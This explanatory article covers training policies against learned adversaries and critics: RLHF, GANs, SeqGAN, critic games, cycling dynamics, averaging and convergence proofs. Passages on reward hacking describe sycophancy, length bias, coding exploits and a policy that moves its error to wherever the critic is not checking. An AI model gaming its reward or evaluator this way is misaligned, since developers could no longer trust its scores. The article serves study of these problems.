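# Training a policy against a learned adversary or critic

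## What is a learned adversary, and what does it do for a policy in training?

A learned adversary is a model that developers train alongside another model, the task policy, with a reward that rises when the task policy does worse at its task. For example, an adversary might learn to tell the task policy's writing from human writing, or to find mistakes in it. Co-training means updating both models in the same run, together or in turns. Co-training became popular in image generation after 2014, and researchers have since applied it to simulated robots and language models. Its main promise is a training signal that adapts as the task policy changes.

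### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a framework for making sequential decisions under uncertainty, with delayed consequences. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) denotes the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ by $\pi(a\mid s)$ and defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward is a number that the environment returns after an action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or word fragments) written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete.

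Policy gradient methods improve a policy by trial. The policy samples an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a scorer returns a reward $R(x,y)$, and the update moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ along

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely. The update therefore makes answers that score above the baseline $b$ more likely and those that score below it less likely. The baseline is often the output of a value function, a model that predicts the expected reward from a given state onward. The baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction. The formula uses only the reward's value, not its derivative with respect to the answer, so the scorer can be a person, a software test or another neural network.

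In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the scorer is a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the recipe in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. The last step has the objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write it,

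$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second term, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the policy multiplies the starting model's odds of one answer over another by ten only if the reward model scores the first answer higher by $\beta\ln 10$, about $2.3\beta$.

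Most of this training in language models uses one of three algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes policy-gradient steps but limits the size of each, typically by clipping, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, which removes the need for a value function. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) describes it as directly maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences, with the ratio between the policy and the starting model in place of a reward.

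### Reward hacking and the fixed target

Developers want a true quality $r^\star(x,y)$ but train on a measured stand-in $\tilde r(x,y)$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the measured reward by exploiting its errors, without improving the intended performance. Wang and colleagues call the difference $r^\star-\tilde r$ the proxy gap and connect the problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

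Suppose the task policy writes short biographies, and one of them says Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911. She won it in 1903; her 1911 prize was for chemistry. A reward model may have learned from human preferences that good biographies contain exact dates. It can then score 1911 as highly as 1903, and training against it favours more dates, whether or not they are correct. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists forms of reward hacking that researchers have documented in language models, including a bias towards long answers, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and exploits in coding tasks.

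A fixed reward model makes this worse over time. Its training data cover the kind of answer that earlier models gave. As optimisation moves the policy away from such answers, the reward model has to score answers unlike most of its training examples, and any errors it makes there persist for as long as training runs. The KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the kind of answer in the training data, but it doesn't correct the errors. *RLAC* (2025), which trains a language model against another that looks for faults in its answers, adds that such constraints also limit exploration.

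An alternative is to update the scorer during training too. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes Cooper, a method that optimises the policy and the reward model jointly to avoid the brittleness of a static reward signal. Joint updating can be non-adversarial, as when developers periodically refit the reward model to new human preferences. Wang and colleagues report that Wolf and colleagues found such refitting can slow reward hacking but brings smaller gains with each round. An adversarial version gives the two models opposing objectives. In APO, another method in the same survey, the reward model and the language model play an alternating game, and the reward model adapts to the language model's current outputs without new human labels at every step.

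Whether a changing evaluator gives the policy a better target depends on what grounds the evaluator. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other without outside grounding can settle on shared shortcuts. In the Curie case, co-training will not reliably remove the wrong year unless at least one model's reward depends on information about when she won the prize.

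### The generative adversarial network

The modern pattern for co-training comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two parts. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. The paper's analogy is a contest between counterfeiters and police, in which each side's progress forces the other to improve. Formally, both networks act on one quantity:

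$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The discriminator raises $V$ by pushing $D(x)$ towards 1 on real samples and $D(G(z))$ towards 0 on generated ones. The generator lowers $V$ by pushing $D(G(z))$ towards 1.

For a fixed generator whose samples have density $p_g$, a little calculus gives the optimal discriminator:

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

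An image three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output gets a score of 0.75. With $D^*$ substituted into $V$, the generator minimises $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\|p_g)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere.

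Game theory has terms for the parts of this result. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines a zero-sum game as one in which the players' costs sum to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. (A constant-sum game, in which the payoffs sum to some other fixed number, has the same equilibria.) The function $D^*$ is a best response, the policy that does best against a fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. The matched generator and the discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere are a Nash equilibrium, because no discriminator can do better than chance when the two distributions are identical, and no change to the generator affects its score when the discriminator always outputs ½.

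In practice, training differs from this in two ways. Training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator step takes too much computation, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternate $k$ discriminator steps with one generator step, and used $k=1$ in their experiments. They also change the generator's objective. Early in training, the discriminator gives generated samples a near-zero probability of being real, and $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is then almost flat with respect to the discriminator's raw score (before conversion to a probability). At $D(G(z))=0.01$, the slope is only 0.01 in size. If the generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead, the slope is 0.99. The fixed point stays the same, but the game is no longer strictly zero-sum.

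The 2014 paper warned that training a generator too long without updating the discriminator can make it map many noise inputs to the same output. This is mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few repeated patterns. Padala and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, describe generators that produce the same sharp images every time. They also point out that the optimality argument assumes networks that can represent any distribution, which no finite network can do.

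### What changes in reinforcement learning

A GAN's discriminator is a differentiable function of the image, so the generator gets both a score and a gradient that gives a direction of improvement for every pixel, such as slightly brighter or slightly darker. This doesn't work for text because, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) observe in *SeqGAN*, a slight change to a token usually corresponds to no token in the vocabulary. The discriminator's gradient might favour nudging "1911" in some direction, but a small step in that direction doesn't produce another word.

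Their solution was to treat the generator as a policy and the discriminator's output on the finished text as its reward. The policy gradient then needs no derivative of the discriminator at all. The price is information. If the Curie biography scores 0.3, that number does not locate the trouble in the year. To spread the score over individual tokens, Yu and colleagues complete each partial text $N$ times and average the results:

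$$Q(Y_{1:t-1},\,y_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(Y^{\,n}_{1:T}\big).$$

Here $Y_{1:t-1}$ is the text so far, $y_t$ is the next token, and each $Y^{\,n}_{1:T}$ is a full text that begins with both. If completions after "1911" score lower on average than completions after "1903", the update shifts probability toward 1903, the correct year. This takes $N$ extra completions at every position but the last, which is a lot of computation for long answers. GRPO in its usual form skips this step and assigns the whole answer's score to every token, so the effect of one wrong year shows up only when many samples are compared.

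The training data also change more than in a GAN. A GAN's generator always receives noise from the same distribution, and only the discriminator's examples change. In reinforcement learning, an adversary may choose the task policy's inputs, and each update to such an adversary changes what the task policy trains on. In tasks with many steps, changing an early action also changes the later states for both players. As the data change, scores become outdated. Yu and colleagues periodically retrain their discriminator on fresh outputs and an equal number of real texts to keep it in step with the generator. Neither player has a fixed objective, so guarantees for policy gradients on a fixed reward do not carry over.

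### Four kinds of adversary, and who pays whom

Learned adversaries differ in what they produce, and the product determines what evidence can settle the rewards. The Curie biography shows the differences.

A discriminator estimates the probability that the biography came from a reference set, such as encyclopedia entries by human writers. The task policy's reward rises with that probability, while the discriminator's reward rises when it labels the biography as generated and the encyclopedia entries as real. Imitation learning methods use this arrangement. However, nothing in it checks whether the year is correct, so the error "1911" may not lower the task policy's reward if the prose around it reads like an encyclopedia.

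A critic identifies a flaw in the task policy's output, such as the wrong year for Curie's physics prize, which she won in 1903. *RLAC* uses biographies as a test case. Its critic proposes one fact that is likely to be wrong, and a validator, an external check of a specific claim, determines whether it is. If the fact is false, the critic receives 1 and the task policy 0; if it is true, the rewards are reversed. The rewards always add up to one, which makes the game constant-sum. The critic earns nothing for harshness alone. But if it misses the wrong year and disputes Curie's birth in Warsaw, which is correct, the task policy receives 1 for a biography that contains an error. Where no validator exists, a judge, meaning a model that decides between the task policy and the critic, can set both rewards, as in debate.

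Some adversaries write convincing wrong answers. Such a model writes a rival biography that deliberately gives the wrong year, 1911, in the most credible prose it can produce. It is rewarded when a verifier, a learned model that scores whether a whole answer is correct, accepts the text. The same verifier scores the task policy's biographies, so the policy is indirectly penalized if the verifier scores a polished false biography above the policy's correct one. Developers can then train the verifier on the false texts it accepted. They need to know the right answer during training to tell a successful deception from a correct biography.

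An attacker chooses what the task policy has to respond to, and the task policy does the writing. For example, the attacker might learn to request a biography of Curie, because the years of her two Nobel Prizes are easy to confuse. If the task policy puts "1911" in the wrong place, it loses reward and the attacker gains the same amount. Schott and colleagues describe attacks in control tasks that disturb the policy's observations or the dynamics of its environment.

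The word "critic" has an older, unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy and the critic is its value function. Halfway through the Curie biography, a value function might predict a reward of 0.6. Its training loss measures the error in such predictions, so a bad biography does not in itself lower that loss. In *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, Pfau and Vinyals (2016) write that the actor and its value function typically have complementary losses, whereas a GAN's two networks push the same loss in opposite directions.

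They also construct a case in which the two coincide. An environment randomly shows either the actor's image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the image is real. The actor's images cannot influence that choice, so its true policy gradient is always zero. The value function still learns which features go with real images, the actor shifts towards those features, and the value function then has to lower its estimate for them. This is the GAN game, and it is adversarial only because the actor cannot affect the reward. In the biography task the actor can affect the reward, since replacing 1911 with 1903 makes the text more accurate, and a value function can learn to predict the improvement without working against the actor.

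## Why can two policies trained against each other circle instead of settling?

A single model trained on a fixed loss lowers that loss with every small enough gradient step, so it cannot return to a point it has left. In co-training, each player's step also changes the other player's loss. Both players can therefore improve against their current opponent at every step and still move in a loop, even in a game where each controls only one number.

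### The xy game

The first player changes a number $x$ to lower the product $xy$, and the second player changes $y$ to raise it. The point (0,0) is a Nash equilibrium because when either number is 0, changing the other leaves the product at 0. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, derive this game by simplifying a GAN whose generator and discriminator are both linear.

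The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding the two equations makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

With $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01. From (1,0) the pair moves to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). After 100 steps it has circled the equilibrium about one and a half times, and its distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{50}$, about 1.64. A smaller step only slows the growth. With $\eta=0.01$, a thousand steps cover about the same arc and increase the distance by 5%.

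*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) gives a geometric reason. Infinitely small steps would trace a circle around the equilibrium, but a step of finite size follows the tangent and so always ends outside the circle.

Developers of GANs mostly update the two networks in turns, as *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) points out. In the xy game, the second player then responds to the new $x$, so $y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_{t+1}$, and the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays the same at every step. For $\eta=0.1$ and a start at (1,0), that quantity is 1, which confines the pair to a slightly flattened circle. Its distance from equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026 forever, so the pair neither diverges nor converges.

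What's missing is friction. Suppose the second player has to pay $y^2/2$ for large values of $y$, a penalty with weight 1. Its payoff becomes $xy-y^2/2$, with slope $x-y$, and the simultaneous update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{t+1}\\y_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_t\\y_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are $0.95\pm0.087i$. Because they are complex, each update rotates the point around the equilibrium. Their modulus, $\sqrt{0.91}\approx0.954$, is the average factor by which the distance from the equilibrium changes per step. The two players therefore spiral inward, to roughly a hundredth of their starting distance after 100 steps. The equilibrium is still (0,0), because the penalty and its slope are both zero there. The first player has no penalty but still settles, because its updates depend only on $y$.

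Too much friction slows convergence. At weight 2, the rotation disappears and the distance shrinks by about 10% per step in the long run. At weight 10, the second player barely reacts to $x$, and the distance along the slowest direction shrinks by only 1% per step.

### A test by eigenvalues

The same calculation works for much larger models that are already close to an equilibrium. There, one round of updates is almost the same as multiplying a small displacement from the equilibrium by a matrix. This matrix is the Jacobian of the update, the table of its partial derivatives. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses the Jacobian's eigenvalues to test for convergence. If every eigenvalue has modulus below 1, training that starts close enough converges, at a rate set by the largest modulus. If any modulus exceeds 1, training generally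 fails to converge. If all of them equal 1, as with alternating steps in the xy game, the test is inconclusive.

For simultaneous steps there is a more informative version. Take the Jacobian of the gradients themselves, before multiplication by the step size, and write an eigenvalue as $-a+ib$. Here $a$ measures the pull towards equilibrium and $b$ the rotation. The corresponding eigenvalue of the update is $1+\eta(-a+ib)$, and its modulus is below 1 only if $a$ is positive and

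$$\eta<\frac{2a}{a^2+b^2}.$$

The plain xy game has $a=0$, so no step size works. With the penalty of weight 1, $a=\tfrac12$ and $a^2+b^2=1$, so any step size below 1 works. Convergence is still slow when $a$ is positive but small. If $a=0.01$ and $b=1$, the step size has to stay below about 0.02, and even the best choice reduces the squared distance by only 0.01% per step. Mescheder had observed eigenvalues of this kind in GANs in earlier work.

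### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder and colleagues apply the test to about the smallest GAN possible, which they call the Dirac-GAN. All real data sit at the point 0. The generator puts all its samples at a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator gives any point $z$ the score $\psi z$, where a higher score means "more likely generated". Each network thus has one parameter. With the original GAN loss, the generator lowers and the discriminator raises

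$$-\log\big(1+e^{-\theta\psi}\big),$$

apart from a constant. Close to (0,0) this is approximately $\tfrac12\theta\psi-\log 2$, which is the xy game at half strength. The eigenvalues of its gradients are $\pm i/2$. Simultaneous steps move outward at every learning rate, while alternating steps went round in stable cycles in the experiments.

Suppose the samples start to the right of the data, so $\theta$ is positive. The discriminator raises $\psi$ for as long as $\theta$ is positive, and a larger $\psi$ pushes the samples left harder. So $\psi$ and the push both peak just as the samples reach the data, where the generator should stop. The samples overshoot, $\psi$ starts to fall, and the same thing happens on the other side.

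A GAN's architecture and data affect whether it circles or settles. Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that ordinary GANs converge locally, under some further assumptions, if the real and generated distributions both have a density over the whole space. The Dirac-GAN doesn't meet that condition because its data occupy a single point. Mescheder and colleagues argue that photographs don't meet it either, since realistic images probably fill only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. The loss does nothing to flatten the discriminator's slope off that surface.

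They then tested several proposed repairs on the Dirac-GAN:

| Method | What it changes | Result on the Dirac-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularised GAN | Nothing | Circles or moves outward |
| Wasserstein GAN, fixed number of discriminator steps | Replaces the loss with a difference in scores and caps the discriminator's slope | Does not converge |
| WGAN-GP | Pulls the slope towards a fixed positive size | Does not converge |
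| Instance noise | Adds random noise to real and generated samples | Converges locally |
| Zero-centred gradient penalty | Charges the discriminator for any slope | Converges locally |

Within its cap on the discriminator's slope, the Wasserstein version is exactly the xy game, so it circles too. The discriminator's best slope also jumps between −1 and 1 when the samples cross the data, which a fixed number of small steps cannot follow. This negative result does not cover a discriminator trained to its optimum before each generator update. WGAN-GP fails because the equilibrium requires a slope of zero, while the penalty pushes the slope away from zero. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that others have used WGAN-GP successfully on images, so failing to reach the exact equilibrium evidently does not rule out good samples.

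The two methods that work both damp the rotation. A zero-centred gradient penalty penalizes the squared slope of the discriminator's score, which is $\psi^2$ in the Dirac-GAN, so it has the same form as the penalty on $y$ in the xy game. Instance noise acts less directly, by spreading the real points to both sides of 0. A sloped discriminator then misjudges some of them, so it can lower its loss by reducing its slope. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the pull towards equilibrium is $a=\sigma^2/4$ until $\sigma^2$ reaches 2, where the rotation disappears.

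For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove local convergence when the discriminator's gradient is penalised only at real data. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it. It covers only training that starts near the equilibrium, whereas their image experiments started from untrained networks. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, unregularised training soon ended in mode collapse, while the penalty kept training stable.

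### Rock-paper-scissors between policies

Whole policies can circle as well. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a policy that always plays rock is to always play paper. The best response to that is to always play scissors, and the best response to scissors is to always play rock, so three successful rounds of training bring the policy back to where it began.

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to an assumption behind self-play, the practice of training a policy against its own latest version. Self-play assumes that a policy that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This is true if the game is transitive, meaning that each policy has a single strength rating and the difference in ratings decides the result. In a cyclic game, a policy's wins against some opponents are offset by equal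 losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between policies is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

A basic cyclic game represents two policies as points $v$ and $w$ in a disc and gives the first a payoff of $v_1w_2-v_2w_1$. Three points evenly spaced around the disc form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. The gradient of the payoff with respect to $v$ is $(w_2,-w_1)$, which is at right angles to $w$. When the opponent is a recent copy of the same policy, training therefore moves the policy sideways around the disc, as in the xy game.

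A task policy and a critic play different roles, so that theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but games with unequal roles can cycle too. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a broad family of learners that choose actions to maximise total past payoff minus a regularisation term. In zero-sum games like Matching Pennies, whose equilibrium mixes all the available actions, almost every run keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. The penalty on $y$ damps cycling because it is part of the payoff, whereas this regularisation doesn't because it only changes how a learner responds to past payoffs.

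A task policy's win rate can stay constant while the policy and its critic keep circling. Suppose a task policy writes biographies of Marie Curie and, because its capacity is limited, always gets one date, place or name wrong. The critic can check only one of these three categories at a time. While it checks dates, the policy learns to put its error in the places. When the critic switches to places, the policy moves the error to the names. If developers measure the policy's win rate after each of its updates, they see 100% every time, even though every biography still contains one error. Padala and Gujar report a similar problem with GANs, whose loss curves do not indicate convergence and can diverge while the images look realistic.

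Two players can cycle even if each does enough computation to find an exact best response in every episode. Condon showed in 1990 that this can happen even in simple games with several states, according to Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*. Policy gradient players with equal learning rates can also cycle, and the convergence proof by Daskalakis and colleagues relies on the two-timescale rule, which has one player learn much faster than the other. Self-play can also stall without cycling. According to *DiffFP* (2025), local minima or a policy network with too little capacity can halt it even in a transitive game.

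### Averaging past policies

An opponent can always beat any single policy in the rock-paper-scissors cycle, but a player that picks one of the three with equal probability before each game plays the equilibrium. Game theorists measure this improvement by exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent could gain against a policy beyond the value of the game. With a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, exploitability falls from 1 for always playing rock to 0 for the random mixture.

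Averaging also solves the xy game with alternating steps. Since $x_{t+1}-x_t=-\eta y_t$, adding up the first $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}y_t=\frac{x_0-x_T}{\eta T}.$$

The numerator stays bounded while the denominator grows. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1 from (1,0), the average $y$ is within about 0.02 of zero, even though $y$ still swings between −1 and 1. With simultaneous steps, the numerator grows exponentially, and Gidel and colleagues show that the average diverges too. If limits on $x$ and $y$ stop the outward movement, the average does converge, but *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) warns that convergence can be arbitrarily slow when the limits are wide.

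The general argument uses regret, the difference between a player's total loss and the loss it would have had with the best single choice in hindsight. Let $J(x,y)$ be the first player's loss, $V^*$ the value of the game, and $R_1(T)$ and $R_2(T)$ the two players' regrets after $T$ rounds. Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, give a bound which implies that the average choice $\bar x_T$ satisfies

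$$\max_y J(\bar x_T,y)-V^*\le\frac{R_1(T)+R_2(T)}{T}.$$

The left side is the exploitability of the average. It goes to zero if both regrets grow more slowly than $T$. Suitable gradient methods guarantee this slower growth when choices are bounded and the game is convex-concave, meaning that $J$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$. Convexity makes the loss of an average no greater than the average of the losses, so $\bar x_T$ does at least as well against any fixed opponent as the past choices did on average.

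Updating the two policies in turn, rather than simultaneously, can make the average converge faster. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) proves that with alternating updates, the average's error after $T$ steps falls in proportion to $1/T$ in zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action some probability. The paper's numerical analysis suggests a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ for simultaneous updates, at which halving the error would take four times as many steps instead of twice as many.

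The argument fails for neural networks because their loss is not convex in their weights. For example, suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. The weights (1,1) and (−1,−1) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (0,0), returns zero for every input. Developers can avoid averaging weights by storing past policies and picking one at random for each game, much as they store old outputs for replay or keep a population of opponents. The expected payoff is then the average of the stored policies' payoffs. But the bound also requires low regret from both players, and Kodali and colleagues point out that minimising regret is computationally hard in general when the loss is not convex.

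In practice, averaging weights still often helps. *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (2018) kept a running average of the weights outside the training loop, so the average did not affect training. An average that favoured recent weights did better than one that counted all weights equally. This is plausibly because recent weights are close together, where a network's output changes almost linearly with its weights, while a uniform average still includes the poor networks from early training. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (2020) also cites successful averaging in large GANs, but leaves open whether averaging provably helps when the game is not convex-concave.

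## Under what conditions is convergence proved?

The guarantee for averaging past policies requires a convex loss. In a game with several states, the loss is non-convex even when the policy is just a table of action probabilities, so convergence proofs for co-training need other conditions. Most require one player to stay close to its best response while the other changes slowly, and some also restrict the environment or the adversary.

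### One fast player and one slow player

Daskalakis and colleagues consider two players who each run policy gradient on their own rewards, without seeing the other's actions. The game is zero-sum, has finitely many states and actions, and ends at every step with at least some fixed probability. Each policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. Both players must also sometimes pick a random action, which keeps the noise in their gradient estimates bounded.

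Let $V(x,y)$ be the first player's expected loss when the players use policies $x$ and $y$, and let $x_i$ be the first player's policy in episode $i$. If the first player learns much more slowly than the second, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_y V(x_i,y)\Big]-\min_x\max_y V(x,y)\le\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the average exploitability of the slow player's policies over the whole run. The number of episodes $N$ is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, the numbers of states and actions, and the inverse of the minimum stopping probability. It also depends on a mismatch coefficient, which is large if best responses often reach states where the game rarely starts.

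The learning rate is of order $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ for the slow player and $\varepsilon^{6}$ for the fast one, so the fast rate is larger by a factor of order $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$. Ignoring constants, that factor is about 30,000 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a billion for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents and expect that others can improve them, so the factor is not an estimate of what training needs in practice.

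The proof relies on gradient dominance, a property of table policies. Against a fixed opponent, every local optimum is also global, apart from a small error due to the random exploration. The fast player can therefore get close to a best response with gradient steps alone, and it stays close because its opponent barely moves. The slow player's steps then lower its worst-case loss, $\max_y V(x,y)$.

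The theorem does not guarantee that the fast player's policy is good. For example, suppose both numbers in the xy game are confined to the range from −1 to 1, and $y$ learns 30,000 times as fast as $x$. With small steps, $x$ ends up within about 0.006 of the equilibrium, while $y$ keeps swinging between −1 and 1. Developers who need a good policy for both players can train a second time with the roles swapped.

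Daskalakis and colleagues report a similar asymmetry in Condon's 1990 work on cycling best responses. She studied games in which only one player acts in each state and rewards arrive only at the end. In policy iteration, a player computes the value of each action under its current policy and switches to the best one in every state. If both players do this, they can cycle even when they know the values exactly. But the pair converges if one player uses policy iteration and the other computes a best response in each episode.

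The guarantee also holds only on average over the run. A policy picked at random from the slow player's history has low expected exploitability, but the last policy, which developers would normally deploy, might be worse.

### When an attacker can destabilise the system

Proofs for finite tables don't cover most robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. The simplest continuous case is the linear-quadratic one, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, and costs are quadratic. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) analyze a scheme in this setting that Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. An attacker disturbs the system, and the controller and attacker take turns improving their policies while the other's policy is held fixed.

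With a single number $s$ as the state, the system is

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,\qquad u_t=-Ks_t,\qquad w_t=-Ls_t.$$

The task policy chooses $K$ and the attacker chooses $L$. At each step the attacker's reward is $Qs^2+R_uu^2-R_ww^2$, and the task policy's reward is the negative of this. The attacker is thus rewarded when the state is far from zero, but the last term penalizes the force it uses.

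The example uses $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$. Each step multiplies the state by $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$. The system is stable, meaning the state shrinks toward zero, if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. At the equilibrium, $K$ is about −5.50, $L$ is about 0.88 and the multiplier is 0.36.

Suppose training starts at $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$. The multiplier is 0.63, so the system is stable without a disturbance. The attacker then trains against the fixed $K$. As it raises $L$, the cost rises to infinity as the multiplier approaches 1 at $L\approx2.47$. Beyond that point the state grows without bound, the cost is undefined and training cannot continue. A step size of $10^{-10}$ did not prevent this. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) describes the general problem that, when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful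 attacker is easier to learn than a stable controller.

Zhang and colleagues therefore require more of the starting policy than stability. The extra cost that a disturbance causes must always be smaller than the attacker's charge for it. With one state variable, this robust stability condition becomes

$$\frac{|C|\sqrt{Q+R_uK^2}}{\sqrt{R_w}\,\big(1-|A-BK|\big)}<1.$$

Control theorists call the left side an $H_\infty$ norm. At $K=-4.6$ the norm is 1.33. Its square, 1.76, is the most cost the attacker can cause per unit it is charged for the disturbance. Because this ratio exceeds 1, the attacker always gains by making the disturbance larger. At $K=-6.6$ the norm is 0.95, and the attacker's best response is finite, at $L\approx-2.56$.

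A robust initial policy is not enough if the players update in the wrong way. Starting from $K=-6.6$, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker converge to $L=-2.56$, froze it and trained the task policy, which then destabilised the system. The penalty on the attacker's force counts as a negative cost for the task policy, and a frozen attacker's force is proportional to the state. With $L=-2.56$, the cost per step is about $(K^2-12.6)s^2$. Once $K$ rises above −3.55, this is negative, so a larger state lowers the task policy's cost. Training then keeps increasing $K$ until the system becomes unstable at $K\approx-2.92$.

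Convergence is proved for a double-loop update order. The attacker first trains to its best response against the current $K$, starting from a stable $L$ such as 0. The task policy then takes one natural policy gradient step, and the attacker starts again. The natural policy gradient rescales the ordinary gradient by how strongly the system visits each direction of the state space. If the first $K$ meets the robust stability condition and the step size is small enough, every later $K$ also meets the condition, and the sequence converges to the equilibrium at a rate of $1/N$ after $N$ steps.

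The theorem doesn't cover starting points such as $K=-4.6$, but a preliminary phase can bring them within its conditions by lowering the $H_\infty$ norm directly. The norm drops below 1 at about $K=-4.95$. After this phase, even a scheme in which each player takes one step per round converged in simulation. In other tests, some schemes with several attacker steps per policy step failed even from robust starting points.

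The proof also assumes exact gradients. In *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) extend the convergence guarantee to gradients estimated from sampled runs, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The main difficulty is that the cost can stay finite up to the edge of the robust region, so a rising cost doesn't keep the policy inside. Sampling errors can then push it out unless the proof establishes a safety margin. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the two-timescale proof for finite games doesn't carry over, because it assumes a smoothness that fails when states are unbounded.

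### Imitating an expert

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator to distinguish the task policy's behaviour from an expert's, and uses the discriminator's output to reward the policy. If training converges to the right point, the policy matches the expert.

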